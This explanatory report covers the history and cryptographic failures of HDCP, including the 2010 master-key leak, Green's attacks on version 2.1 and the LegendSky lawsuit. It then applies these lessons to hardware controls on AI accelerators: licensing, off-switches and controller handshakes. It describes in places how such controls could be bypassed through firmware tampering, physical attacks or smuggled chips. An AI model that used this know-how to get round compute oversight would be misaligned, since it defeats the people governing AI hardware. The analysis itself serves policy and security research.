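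About two weeks after the master key was published, Rob Johnson, a co-author of Crosby's in 2001, and Mikhail Rubnich of Stony Brook University in New York released free software that ran HDCP's handshake and cipher on an ordinary processor. *Software HDCP workaround released* (Mason, 2010) reported the release on 30 September. According to Help Net Security's *HDCP encryption/decryption code released*, the software processed about 180 frames a second at 640 by 480 pixels on a 2.33 GHz Intel Xeon. That is about 55 million pixels a second, so a single core fell just short of the 62 million or so needed for full high definition (1080p) at 30 frames a second. Ubergizmo's *HDCP Exploit Released And Is Capable Of Decrypting 1080p Video In Real-time* (2010) gives the developer's estimate that two cores of a high-end processor and about 1.6 GB of memory would be enough.

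A pirate using software still needed equipment to capture the encrypted signal from the cable and feed it to the computer. Waldrop was therefore right that some hardware was necessary, but wrong to suggest that somebody would have to manufacture a chip.

Tim Güneysu and a final-year student, Benno Lomb, at Ruhr University Bochum wanted to know what a complete break would cost. They used a commercial board with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. The university announced in November 2011 that their device took the video from a Blu-ray player, decrypted it and sent it to a screen without HDCP. The materials cost about €200, and the work was a degree thesis. Intel had described the necessary hardware as complex and expensive fourteen months earlier.

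The American engineer Andrew Huang, known as bunnie, demonstrated another device in a talk on 29 December 2011. *Implementation of MITM Attack on HDCP-Secured Links* (bunnie, 2011) describes an FPGA-based box that worked on high-definition links in real time. ("MITM" stands for "man in the middle", a device that sits between two others and interferes with their communication.) The box used the master key to place Huang's own text and pictures over the video without decrypting it, and he presented this as a use that did not circumvent copyright. According to his blog, the hardware was already on sale when he gave the talk.

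### The effect on piracy

HDCP's failure probably made little difference to the supply of pirated films, because pirates had better sources. The video on an HDMI cable is uncompressed, so a two-hour film in full high definition, at 24 frames a second and three bytes per pixel, comes to about 1.1 terabytes, over twenty times the capacity of a 50 GB Blu-ray disc. A pirate would have to store all of that, or compress it as it arrived, to end up with something similar to what was already on the disc. Felten wrote in 2006 that there was no affordable way to capture such a stream.

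Copying a film from its disc was easier than using the master key to capture it. Tools for copying discs were freely available in 2010, according to a Washington Post report summarised in M+E Daily's *Implications of Reported HDCP Encryption Crack*. The Post also quoted a lawyer who thought the leak had "no commercial meaning". High-definition films were already plentiful on pirate sites before the key was published. Even the Bochum researchers, who had just built a working device, thought it would be of little interest to pirates, who had simpler alternatives.

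Techdirt quoted Michael Weinberg, a critic of the FCC's decision, arguing that the leak had made HDCP useless because one motivated person could make the first copy and everyone else could share it. But if one copy is enough, HDCP was already of little use before the leak against the sharing of any film that somebody had copied from a disc.

The exceptions are programmes for which the cable was the best source. The films in the FCC's decision are the clearest case, because studios wanted to send them to people's homes before they came out on disc. A reader of Schneier's blog mentioned television series, which viewers could record on a cable company's box but not pass on in full quality. HDCP may have been a real obstacle in such cases. No good before-and-after count of pirated copies shows how much the leak changed, so the case for a small effect rests on the availability of easier sources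 and on the judgement of people who knew the technology.

Paul Kocher, the president of the security company Cryptography Research, said the key would let its holder "play god for this protocol". Gizmodo's *HDCP Master Key Is Real, But It Won't Do You Much Good* repeated his words, but as the headline suggests, this power was less useful than it sounded.

### HDCP as a way to make manufacturers sign

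The industry paid for HDCP even though it did so little against pirates. Felten's explanation in 2006 was that the encryption existed "only as a hook on which to hang lawsuits". Once the signal on the cable was encrypted, a company that built a television or converter without signing the licence risked a lawsuit under the DMCA. EFF's *DMCA Encourages Bad Security* (2006) concluded that the law rewarded Hollywood for choosing cheap, weak protection.

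Felten reasoned partly by elimination. When Intel designed HDCP, pirates could not afford to capture uncompressed video, so the encryption had little to prevent. He expected the master key to be public by the time they could. The encryption would therefore keep out many pirates for hardly any time, but it would support lawsuits throughout.

A simple "do not copy" flag in the signal would have needed far fewer gates than a cipher, but it would not have given the industry a basis for lawsuits, according to Fred von Lohmann, a copyright lawyer who commented on Felten's post. Technology companies had secured a clause in the DMCA that spared them from having to obey such flags, so a protection scheme needed encryption or a handshake to get the law's support. This would explain why the industry included some cryptography in HDCP but did not care much about its quality.

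Von Lohmann had predicted, in a comment on another of Felten's posts, that the licence would go on restricting devices long after somebody had broken HDCP. He pointed to DVDs, whose encryption had failed years earlier while the licensing body kept its control over players. The HDCP licence likewise continued to restrict devices after the master key was published in 2010. Huang, for example, had the key and could have decrypted everything, but the box he sold avoided doing so.

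The control was never complete. Another commenter said that many DVD players had hidden settings to turn off regional restrictions, which the studios had failed to eliminate. Von Lohmann replied that the DVD licensing body had recently sued Samsung over a player that made this too easy, and that it was no longer on sale. Small manufacturers may have felt more pressure. The HDMI developer who commented in 2010 put the cost of entering the market at $15,000 for an HDMI licence, another $15,000 for HDCP keys and $100,000 for compliance testing. These are one person's figures, but such costs might make a new company hesitate.

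It is less clear whether anyone intended HDCP to be weak. An engineer who had worked on several failed security systems told Felten that the usual cause was managers cutting the security budget as they would for any other feature, without understanding that a third of the circuits might provide almost none of the protection. Felten agreed this was possible, but thought that managers who really cared about security would have listened when their engineers "pounded the table".

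## What did HDCP 2 repair?

HDCP 2 removed the flaw that had let anyone with the keys of forty devices work out the keys of all the others. The specification for version 2.0, the *HDCP Interface Independent Adaptation Specification* (2008), is dated 23 October 2008, almost two years before the master key appeared on Pastebin. Each HDCP 2 receiver has its own RSA key pair, and Digital Content Protection, the licensing body, signs a certificate for the public key. The receivers' private keys are unrelated, so a pirate who extracts the keys of forty televisions can impersonate only those forty.

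HDCP 2 did less for transmitters, which got no certificates. Researchers soon found two flaws in version 2.1. HDCP 1 equipment also stayed in use, so HDCP 2 had to work alongside the broken system.

### What each device holds

In HDCP 2.2, a receiver's 522-byte certificate contains a 40-bit receiver ID, the receiver's public key and the licensing body's signature, according to Digital Content Protection's *HDCP Interface Independent Adaptation Specification* (2012). Every transmitter carries the licensing body's public key and uses it to check the signature. The matching private key is HDCP 2's root key, and no player or television contains any part of it. In HDCP 1, by contrast, every device's keys were sums of entries in the master key.

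| | HDCP 1 | HDCP 2 (versions 2.1 and 2.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver's identifier | 40-bit KSV | 40-bit ID in a signed certificate |
| Receiver's own secret | Forty 56-bit device keys | One 1024-bit RSA private key |
| Transmitter's secret | Forty 56-bit device keys | A 128-bit constant, the same in every device |
| Licensing body's secret | Master key of 1,600 numbers | 3072-bit RSA root key |
| Secret shared on a link | 56 bits | 128 bits |
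| Receiver's check value | 16 bits | 256 bits |
| Time limit for that value | 100 ms | 1 second, or 200 ms for a known receiver |
| Test that the receiver is near | None | Reply within 7 ms |
| Time limit for a repeater's list | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Largest network | 7 levels, 128 devices | 4 levels, 32 devices |

These limits come from the general specification. Separate documents adapt HDCP 2 to HDMI, DisplayPort and other connections, where the limits may differ.

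The receiver's key has stayed at 1024 bits. The receiver circuit in Intel's *HDCP 2.3 RX Architecture*, designed for the latest version, stores the private key as two 512-bit factors. Synopsys' *Why Large, High-Res Displays Need HDCP 2.3* gives the key's length as 2048 bits, but that does not fit Intel's layout. A 1024-bit RSA key is short by modern standards, but breaking one would expose only a single receiver. The signatures that all receivers depend on use the longer root key.

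### The handshake

The first connection between a player and a television goes as follows.

1. The transmitter sends a 64-bit pseudo-random number. The receiver answers with its certificate and states whether it is a repeater.
2. The transmitter checks the signature on the certificate. It then picks a random 128-bit number, the *pair secret*, encrypts it with the receiver's public key and sends it. (The specification calls this number a "Master Key", but it is unrelated to HDCP 1's master key.)
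3. The transmitter verifies the signature on the revocation list and looks for the receiver's ID there.
4. The receiver sends a random number of its own and decrypts the pair secret with its private key. It computes a check value from the pair secret and the transmitter's random number. The transmitter has to get this value within one second, and it has to match the transmitter's own result.
5. The receiver encrypts the pair secret with an internal key and gives the result to the transmitter to store. This is *pairing*, and the stored copy has to arrive within 200 milliseconds of the check value.
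6. The transmitter tests whether the receiver can answer a question within 7 milliseconds.
7. The transmitter picks a random 128-bit session key and sends it in encrypted form. After at least another 200 milliseconds, it can start sending protected video.

Pairing saves time on later connections. The transmitter returns the stored copy, the receiver decrypts it with its internal key, and the two devices skip the slow RSA calculation. A paired receiver therefore has only 200 milliseconds to produce its check value.

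The fourth step would stop somebody who had merely copied a genuine television's certificate, because decrypting the pair secret requires the television's private key. With HDCP 1, an attacker could have obtained the missing secret from the master key, but calculating an HDCP 2 private key from the public one would require breaking RSA.

HDCP 2 encrypts the video with AES, the standard cipher that banks and governments use, instead of HDCP's own cipher. Someone who extracts a television's private key and also has the constant in the table can decrypt recordings of that television's earlier links, but learns nothing about the links of other televisions.

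Repeaters still report the devices below them. Version 2.1 added an acknowledgement that lets a repeater confirm its list arrived intact. Digital Content Protection's *Errata to HDCP Interface Independent Adaptation Specification Revision 2.1* (2011) allowed one second for the acknowledgement, and version 2.2 allows 200 milliseconds.

### Who checks the transmitter?

The transmitter never proves its identity in this handshake. It has no certificate, private key or identifier of its own. Its only built-in secret is the *global constant*, a 128-bit number that the licensing body gives to licensees and that is the same in every HDCP 2 device. The latest version, HDCP 2.3, keeps this arrangement. Intel's guide to HDMI circuits describes an HDCP 2.3 transmitter whose key store holds only the global constant.

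The receiver does not test for the constant during the handshake, so an unlicensed player could complete it without the constant. But both devices combine the constant with the session key when they encrypt and decrypt the video, so the unlicensed player's video would appear as noise on the screen.

HDCP 2 therefore falls short of mutual authentication. A receiver must prove that it holds a specific private key, for which the licensing body has signed a certificate. A transmitter proves only that it holds a constant shared by every licensed device, and it does so only after the video starts. Anyone who extracts the constant from one device has it for all of them. The licensing body cannot revoke the constant without cutting off every genuine device, and it cannot revoke a single rogue transmitter because transmitters have no ID to put on a revocation list.

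Letting a receiver accept any transmitter was reasonable for protecting films, because the film starts in the player and the studio wants to know where it is going. Somebody with a fake player can do little harm by showing his own pictures on a television. But the receiver will also do calculations for an attacker, and in version 2.1 one of those calculations was useful for an attack.

### Green's analysis of version 2.1

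In August 2012 the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote *A cryptanalysis of HDCP v2.1* on his blog, as an exercise in finding flaws in a protocol he had never looked at before. He observed that the handshake looked very much like TLS, which protects connections to websites, and wondered why the designers had not just used TLS.

His more serious finding concerned pairing. Some receivers have no safe place to store the pair secret, so they encrypt it and leave it with the transmitter. To encrypt it, the receiver uses a *mask*, a string of bits as long as the secret, and flips each bit of the secret where the mask has a one. Applying the same mask again flips those bits back, so a receiver must never use a mask twice.

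In version 2.1, the mask depended on the receiver's internal key and the random number the transmitter sent. The internal key never changed, so a transmitter that repeated an old number would get the old mask.

For example, suppose the values are four bits long, the mask is 1010 and a genuine player's pair secret is 0110. The encrypted copy is then 1100, which an eavesdropper can record. He connects to the television posing as a player, repeats the genuine player's random number and offers 1100 as his own pair secret. The television applies the mask 1010 to it and returns 0110, the genuine player's secret.

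Green concluded that the attacker might then be able to decrypt films he had recorded earlier, and might also use the secret in new sessions with the same player. Under the specification, the attacker would also need the global constant, which he could get from any licensed device. Martin Kaiser confirmed the flaw on a European Samsung television and a Galaxy S II phone. Green had originally believed nobody had deployed HDCP 2 yet.

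The flaw did less damage than the 2010 leak and was much easier to repair. An attacker had to contact each receiver whose secrets he wanted, and he could not forge certificates for new ones. Green took his post down to give manufacturers time and restored it on 27 August, three weeks after first publishing it. By then the licensing body had written version 2.2, in which the mask depends on random numbers from both devices. The mask therefore changes even if an impostor repeats his own number, because the receiver contributes a new one each time. Version 2.2 also forbids transmitters from storing pairing data for receivers built to version 2.0.

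Green thought these changes dealt with the problem "at least in new devices". Version 2.2 devices still had to work with most equipment built to 2.0 and 2.1, so flawed receivers remained in people's homes.

Crosby and colleagues had advised the industry in 2001 to adopt standard cryptography, and HDCP 2 did. But its designers combined the standard parts in a protocol of their own, and the way they combined them created the pairing flaw, which attackers could exploit without breaking AES or RSA. Green advised avoiding protocol design if possible, and otherwise keeping protocols as simple as possible.

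### The seven-millisecond test

HDCP 2 also tries to stop people from sending protected video to a distant receiver over the internet. The transmitter sends a random number and starts a timer. The receiver has to return a fingerprint computed from this number and the handshake secrets. If the correct fingerprint takes longer than 7 milliseconds to arrive, the test fails.

Seven milliseconds is a generous limit for devices in the same room. A signal in an optical fibre could travel about 700 kilometres and back in that time if neither device needed time to calculate. Version 2.2 also lets a transmitter attempt the test up to 1,024 times, so a connection that is only occasionally fast enough could still pass. The test therefore does not show that a receiver is in the same house, though it does rule out one on another continent.

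Some devices were too slow to compute the fingerprint in 7 milliseconds, so version 2.1 added a second form of the test. The receiver computed the fingerprint before the timing began and signaled the transmitter when it was ready. The transmitter then started its clock and sent half of the expected fingerprint, and the receiver had to return the other half.

Each form worked on its own, but Green found that an attacker could mix them. The two devices chose a form by exchanging messages that an attacker between them could alter, so he could make the player use the slow form and the television the quick one. He could then fetch the whole fingerprint from a television in China while a player in New York waited for the television to finish calculating. Once he had the fingerprint, he could tell the player that the television was ready and answer immediately. Green credited Alon Ziv of Discretix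 with finding the flaw first.

Version 2.2 changed the slow form's calculation so that an answer from the quick form no longer matches, but it left the messages unprotected. Green thought the whole test "a stupid feature anyway", since he couldn't see why anyone would want to send HDCP video across the internet.

### Revocation with separate keys

HDCP 2's revocation list works much like HDCP 1's, but it is more useful because an attacker cannot make up a new ID when the licensing body revokes the old one. He has to extract a private key from another receiver. If a pirate sells devices that all copy one television's identity, revoking that identity can block all of them at once.

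A player only has to store about 5 kilobytes of the revocation list, though, which is enough for 944 IDs. The format allows longer lists, but a player that supports only the first part does not have to store the rest. Revocation was designed for occasional leaks, and revoking a thousand separately extracted keys would exceed what the simplest players must store.

### Joining the two generations

HDCP 1 televisions could not all be replaced at once, so the specification allowed converters, which are repeaters that use HDCP 2 on one side and HDCP 1 on the other. A converter lets a new player show films on an old television, or an old player show them on a new one. Receiver IDs have the same format as KSVs, so a converter can pass an old television's KSV up to a new player as if it were a receiver ID. Each generation's revocation list also includes the other's revoked devices.

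Converters also extended HDCP 1's weakness to films that the player sent under HDCP 2. A pirate could connect a counterfeit HDCP 1 receiver, made with the published master key, to a genuine converter. The converter would authenticate the counterfeit and send it the film.

Content owners therefore needed a way to keep some films off the old links. Version 2.1, which the licensing body published ten months after the leak, lets them sort video into two types. *Type 0* video may go to any HDCP device, but *Type 1* video must not go to HDCP 1 devices or to version 2.0 repeaters, which do not receive the type flag. Newer repeaters report any such device connected below them to the player, which can then stop the film.

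The flag protects only films that carry it, and only if repeaters follow it and report accurately. The industry came to divide the two generations largely by resolution. AMD's *HDCP 2.2 v1.0 Product Guide* (2019) describes version 2.2 as typical for ultra-high-definition video and version 1.4 as used at lower resolutions.

### The LegendSky case

Engadget's *Intel, Warner sue over device that strips 4K copy protection* (2016) reports that pirated copies of ultra-high-definition streams from Amazon and Netflix appeared online in November 2015. Suspicion fell on HDFury, a family of small boxes made by the Chinese company LegendSky. The licensing body and Warner Bros. sued LegendSky in a federal court in New York on 31 December.

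Digital Content Protection and Warner Bros.'s *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2015) lists fourteen products but identifies only one, the HDFury Integral, as defeating version 2.2. The plaintiffs said they had tested the Integral and two older models and found that all three decrypted protected video and sent it on unencrypted. They accused LegendSky of selling circumvention devices in breach of the DMCA, and of false advertising for implying that it had the licensing body's approval. They asked for damages, LegendSky's profits, a ban on sales, and the destruction of its stock. The complaint does not link any particular pirated copy to an HDFury box.

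On its own website, LegendSky advertised the Integral as a way to show HDCP 2.2 video on displays that did not support it, and acknowledged that a box removing HDCP for such displays was illegal "to the letter of the law".

LegendSky denied that its device removed the protection. According to Digital Trends, the company said the device only converted the video to HDCP 1.4, which it claimed the DMCA allowed. TorrentFreak's *Warner Bros and Intel Sued Over Defamatory 4K Piracy Claims* reports that LegendSky also filed counterclaims accusing the licensing body of defamation and monopolisation.

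Even if LegendSky was right about how its box worked, the conversion would have removed most of the protection, because anyone with the published master key could decrypt the HDCP 1.4 signal.

The parties settled, according to TechRaptor. No court seems to have ruled on whether the DMCA permits such a conversion. The licensing body and Warner Bros. had more success against another seller, Ace Deal. KitGuru's *4K copyright protection stripper to pay $5 million in damages* reports that Ace Deal had to pay that amount over devices that removed HDCP.

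### HDCP 2 in 2026

The current version is 2.3, which the licensing body published for HDMI in February 2018 and for DisplayPort in January 2019. W3C's *Encrypted Media Extensions HDCP Version Registry* (2025), a reference list for websites that play protected video, still included these specifications in December 2025. Synopsys, which sells HDCP circuit designs, says version 2.3 mainly requires better security inside the device, where manufacturers must protect keys with dedicated hardware and check the running software for tampering.

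No compromise of HDCP 2's root key appears to be publicly known. Green's attacks did not require the key, and neither would a box that converts to HDCP 1.4. Anyone who obtained it could sign certificates for any number of new receivers, and revocation would be as useless as it was after 2010. However, an attacker could not compute the key from a collection of televisions and would have to steal it from the licensing body or break 3072-bit RSA. The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen the key, because a thief might use it secretly.

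## How would an AI accelerator authenticate the controller that governs it?

An HDCP 2 player makes a television prove, with a certificate and a private key, that the licensing body approved it. An AI accelerator could test an off-die controller similarly, but the four best-developed proposals for governing AI chips use slightly different methods. Two have the chip check a signed permit from a regulator, one has chips recognise each other, and the fourth seals the chip and its controller in the same box. James Petrie wrote or co-wrote the detailed versions of three of them, so their shared optimism about feasibility is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

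### Fixed sets of chips

In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, proposed the *fixed set*, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes as a limit on networking. Chips in a pre-authorised group could exchange data at full speed, but their links to any other chip would be slow. A related proposal, which grew out of a US Commerce Department request for comment, limited links leaving the group to 1 gigabyte a second. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a small group with only slow links to other chips would be of little use for it.

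*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. In training, each copy of the model would have to send and receive about 1.3 terabytes at every step, which is over 100 gigabytes a second if a step takes ten seconds. Serving the finished model to users takes only about 1.4 megabytes a second for a group of 72 chips, because little more than text goes in and out.

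Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried a bandwidth limit between two servers with two GPUs each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while generating text, images and video stayed below 1 megabyte a second once the model had loaded. A cap of 1 gigabyte a second would have slowed this small training run without stopping it, but a cap of 1 megabyte a second would have made it impractically slow. A training method designed to communicate rarely cut the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, and they concluded that the limit worked against that method too. Their monitoring software ran on the servers, so the experiment is better evidence for the difference in traffic than for the security of the limit. Training methods are also improving. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters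 across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

A chip can enforce a simple cap without keys, but it needs them to recognise partners that it treats differently. Petrie and Aarne outline a way to do this with a security processor beside each chip. The sender's processor picks a random session key, encrypts it with the approved recipients' public keys and sends it to them. A chip outside this group has no matching private key, so it cannot read the data. Whoever supplies the list of approved public keys decides which chips are in the group. That could be a governance body that approves each request, or the chip's manufacturer, which could supply a table for each device to store. Because all recipients share the session key, an attacker who compromised one could read the sender's traffic and forge more. By a rough estimate, encrypting everything on the fast links of an H100, an Nvidia data-centre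 GPU, would take about 3% of the chip's computing power.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates chip-level network limits as "speculative", its lowest grade, meaning nobody has a clear path to building them. It rates limits in network equipment outside the chip as near-term. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention a 2026 prototype, built by the engineering firm Amodo, that uses programmable network cards to limit the bandwidth of a whole tray of chips.

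### Signed allowances

In *offline licensing*, a chip stops working when its licence runs out. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a version for existing chips. A regulator uses its private key to sign a licence, a small file that names one chip and allows it a set number of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

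When the chip starts up, it checks that the licence has the regulator's valid signature, the chip's own ID and a serial number higher than any the chip has used before. It records the new number so that the owner cannot reuse the licence. It then counts down the licensed cycles and halts at zero until it gets another licence. The chip needs no network connection, because the owner can email the chip's ID to the regulator and load the licence by hand.

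The chip's firmware contains the regulator's public key, and the manufacturer's signature protects the firmware against changes. The design therefore depends on two private keys. The regulator uses one to sign licences that let a particular chip run for a limited time, and the manufacturer uses the other to sign the firmware, including the part that determines whose licences the chip accepts.

RAND's version would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance instead of halting it. RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, a product that lets customers pay to unlock features already built into their processors.

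### The guarantee processor

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting a second, smaller processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with the accelerator. Everything going to or from the accelerator would pass through this processor, which could block a job or encrypt its results. Petrie and Aarne later named it the *guarantee processor*.

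Several parties, such as governments, would hold the keys that authorise the guarantee processor's rules, and the processor would accept new firmware only if an agreed number of them had signed it. It could also stop the accelerator if the owner failed to install an update every three months, for example. To keep the parties from using mandatory updates to impose ever harsher rules, the design could let owners return to a permanent, minimal set. The guarantee processor also has its own private key, which it uses to sign statements about what the accelerator has done.

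The wiring and the enclosure, rather than any of these keys, tie the accelerator to the guarantee processor, so somebody who diverted accelerators from the supply chain before assembly would have unrestricted chips. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge this and propose as a remedy, in a footnote, an accelerator "cryptographically paired so that it cannot operate without a particular secure processor". Of the four proposals, this comes closest to an HDCP handshake, but the footnote does not explain how the pairing would work.

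### Thousands of switches

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes moving the licence check from the firmware into the circuits. Thousands of small security blocks, spread across the chip, would each control something the chip needs, such as a switch that sends data left or right. Each block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner sends to the authoriser, who signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature with a public key wired into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance, which falls with every operation and returns to zero when the power goes off. The authoriser's private key never enters the chip, so an attacker could not extract it by taking the chip apart.

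The circuit for checking a signature needs about 9,000 gates, slightly less than HDCP's designers allowed for their entire system. Even 10,000 of these circuits would use only about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. However, the owner has to send about 10 kilobytes of random-looking numbers out of the data centre, and operators of isolated facilities may worry that somebody could hide confidential data in them.

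The last column below gives the ratings from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. "Needs R&D" means the idea is plausible but lacks a working prototype.

| Design | Who holds the authorising key | What the key authorises | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | Vendor or governance body that approves the members' keys | Fast links between particular chips | Speculative |
| Offline licensing | Regulator | A number of clock cycles on one chip | Near-term on existing security hardware; needs R&D to resist states |
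| Guarantee processor | A group of parties, such as governments | The rules that the processor enforces | Needs R&D |
| Embedded off-switches | Authoriser, such as a regulator | A number of operations for one block | Needs R&D |

### A handshake between accelerator and controller

An accelerator could authenticate an off-die controller by combining parts of these designs with standard methods. The sequence below is one plausible way to do this and does not come from any of the four proposals.

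In the factory, the accelerator and the controller each get a private key, a certificate that chains up to the vendor's root key, and a copy of the root's public key. The controller's certificate must also identify its holder as an approved controller. Otherwise, an owner could present a second accelerator as the controller of the first, since accelerators have vendor certificates too.

When the server starts, the exchange goes as follows.

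1. The accelerator verifies the signature on its own firmware. Its computing circuits stay locked or slow for now.
2. The controller sends its certificate chain. The accelerator follows the signatures up to the vendor's root and confirms that the certificate is for a controller and that the vendor has not revoked it.
3. The accelerator sends a new random number.
4. The controller measures its own firmware and signs the measurements together with the random number.
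5. The accelerator checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of approved firmware.
6. The controller tests the accelerator in the same way, which makes the authentication mutual.
7. The two devices agree on a session key and sign the values they exchanged to create it. They encrypt and authenticate all later messages with this key.
8. The controller sends a short-lived allowance and the accelerator unlocks. It locks again unless the controller renews the allowance in time.

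A counterfeit controller with only a copied certificate or a recording of an old reply would fail at step 5. If the owner had changed a genuine controller's firmware, the signature would still be valid, but the measurements would be wrong, as long as the code that takes them is protected. The signatures in step 7 stop an attacker from letting a genuine controller pass the test and then taking over the conversation.

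A short allowance in step 8 stops the accelerator soon after someone unplugs the controller, but it also stops the accelerator soon after the controller crashes. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests licences that last for days, in case the connection to a distant authoriser fails. A controller in the same rack could renew the accelerator's permission every few minutes, much as an HDCP player rechecks the television every two seconds.

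These steps do not establish that the controller is in the same machine as the accelerator. A genuine controller in another building could answer over a network, and one controller might do so for a thousand accelerators. The pairing in Petrie and colleagues' footnote would help. An accelerator could store the public key of one particular controller when a technician installs it, and reject all others. The controller would also have to refuse to serve any accelerators but its own. But then a broken controller would leave a working accelerator idle until someone authorized to pair it again did so.

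Two industry standards cover much of this exchange. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the standards body DMTF, defines the messages one component uses to request another's certificates, challenge it, obtain signed measurements and open a protected session. With the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), from the Trusted Computing Group, a device derives its keys from a factory secret combined with a measurement of the first firmware it loads. If somebody changes that firmware, the device gets different keys and its old certificate no longer matches them. Neither standard requires an accelerator to stop computing when a check fails, so the accelerator's manufacturer would have to add that.

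### Where the keys are

Nobody must be able to change the accelerator's copy of the vendor's root public key. An attacker who replaced it with a public key of his own could sign certificates for his own controllers, and the accelerator would accept them. The likely locations are these:

| Item | Where it is stored | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's root private key | With the vendor, offline | Secrecy |
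| Vendor's firmware-signing key | With the vendor | Secrecy |
| Vendor's root public key | Read-only memory or fuses in both devices | Nobody can rewrite it |
| Accelerator's private key | Fuses in the accelerator | Secrecy |
| Controller's private key | Protected memory in the controller | Secrecy |
| Both devices' certificates | Ordinary memory | Any change invalidates the signature |
| List of approved controller firmware | Accelerator's firmware | Vendor's signature |
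| Regulator's public key, if a regulator issues licences | Firmware of the device that checks the licences | Vendor's signature |
| Session key | Working memory of both devices | Secrecy; disappears when the power goes off |

The regulator has less control than it may appear to have in the table. Even if only the regulator can issue licences, the vendor can sign new firmware that contains a different regulator key or omits the licence check, so the scheme is still vendor-rooted. Wiring the authoriser's key into the circuits, as in the off-switch design, would remove the vendor's power over finished chips, but the vendor would still choose the key for future chips.

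### What accelerators do today

Nvidia's H100, which is already on sale, has a component that can prevent it from starting. According to the product brief, which Petrie quotes, this component, called the CEC, "authenticates the contents of the GPU firmware ROM before permitting the GPU to boot". This is *secure boot*. The brief also lists rollback protection, which stops an owner from going back to older firmware. However, the CEC checks Nvidia's firmware, and the quoted passage does not describe the GPU checking the CEC.

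The H100 can also prove its identity. Nvidia fuses keys into the GPU at manufacture, and a protected part of the server's main processor verifies the GPU's attestation reports, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which relies on RAND's research. Petrie and Aarne write that Nvidia also supports checking such reports offline. These features exist mainly for cloud computing, where customers want evidence that a rented machine is genuine and that its operator cannot read their data.

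In all these cases somebody else checks the GPU. No accelerator on sale is known to check its controller and refuse to work without an approved one. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even the H100 has no sealed logs or hardware-level oversight. Its counters record activity, but software with enough privileges on the host computer can reset or forge them.

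The public evidence is mostly about the H100, which Nvidia announced in 2022, and newer chips may do more. For example, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that Nvidia's protected mode did not yet work across several GPUs, but it relied on a 2024 source, and Nvidia had by then indicated that the next generation would support this. Multi-GPU support would make attestation more useful for large training runs, but it would not make a GPU depend on an outside controller.

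Existing attestation is also designed for owners who cooperate. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its protected mode would withstand sophisticated physical tampering, and Monfared and colleagues cite researchers who have since broken that mode at low cost. In a governance scheme, the machine's owner is the most likely attacker, whereas a cloud customer can reasonably hope that the operator will not attack its own machines.

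### What firmware could add and what needs new silicon

Petrie estimated in 2024 that existing chips could support offline licensing within a year, with a proof of concept taking about three months and a more robust version about six. The chip would need to verify its firmware, prevent rollback and have some memory that outsiders cannot rewrite. Based on Nvidia's brief, the H100 appears to have all three. No manufacturer is known to have released such firmware in the two years since the estimate, but Petrie was estimating how long the work would take once a manufacturer decided to do it, so the lack of a release does not refute the estimate.

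Checking a nearby controller would probably be a similar task. Petrie and Aarne write that Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain between 10 and 40 small general-purpose processors, and that some of these run the GPU's management system, which has access to everything in the chip. New firmware on those processors could send the challenge, verify the reply and hold back jobs until the check succeeds.

Supporting a controller would take less permanent memory than supporting licences. An H100-type chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of such memory to record used licences, so a regulator would have to issue fewer, larger ones. An accelerator that sends the controller a fresh random number each time does not have to remember old replies. Petrie proposes the same solution for chips without suitable memory, which would have to request a new authorisation from the regulator whenever they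 start.

Chips already sold would have to get the firmware through an update, though. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. The chip could then attest that it has the new firmware and can no longer return to an older version. These incentives might persuade a large cloud company, but somebody with smuggled chips has no warranty to lose and would not install the update. On new chips, the manufacturer can load the firmware and block older versions before the chips leave the factory.

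A firmware check is also only as strong as the secure boot beneath it. Physical attacks can make some chips accept firmware the manufacturer never signed. Petrie expected such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, which would make them less attractive to anyone building a large cluster.

Stronger protection needs new chips, because firmware cannot add thousands of security blocks to a finished chip, wire a regulator's public key into its circuits or install meters that work independently of the existing processors. Petrie expected a hardware version of offline licensing to take two to four years. The hardware version could use the same licences as the firmware version, so a regulator could set up the approval process with existing chips and keep it when the new ones arrive.

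## Which of HDCP's weaknesses would vendor certificates remove?

Vendor certificates would remove the flaw that broke HDCP 1, because an attacker with the private keys of forty controllers would learn nothing about any other controller's key. They would not prevent the theft of a signing key, the extraction of a genuine controller's key or a mistake in the handshake. A successful handshake also cannot show that a genuine controller enforces the right rule.

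The evidence comes from other systems, mainly PC firmware and the protected areas of server processors, so applying it to AI chips is an inference.

### Computing a master key from device keys

HDCP 1 derived every device's keys from one table. With certificates, each device's private key comes from its own random number, and the vendor can sign the matching public key without knowing the private one. Extracting the private keys from forty controllers would therefore not help an attacker recover the vendor's root key.

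Certificates help only if they replace the linear arithmetic. Crosby and colleagues showed that signing HDCP 1's identifiers would have accomplished little, since an attacker could still have calculated the secrets behind them. They worried that Digital Transmission Content Protection (DTCP), a related standard that Intel developed with four Japanese electronics companies, had the same weakness. Its "restricted" form of authentication might have been HDCP's scheme with certificates added, but the companies had published too little for outsiders to tell.

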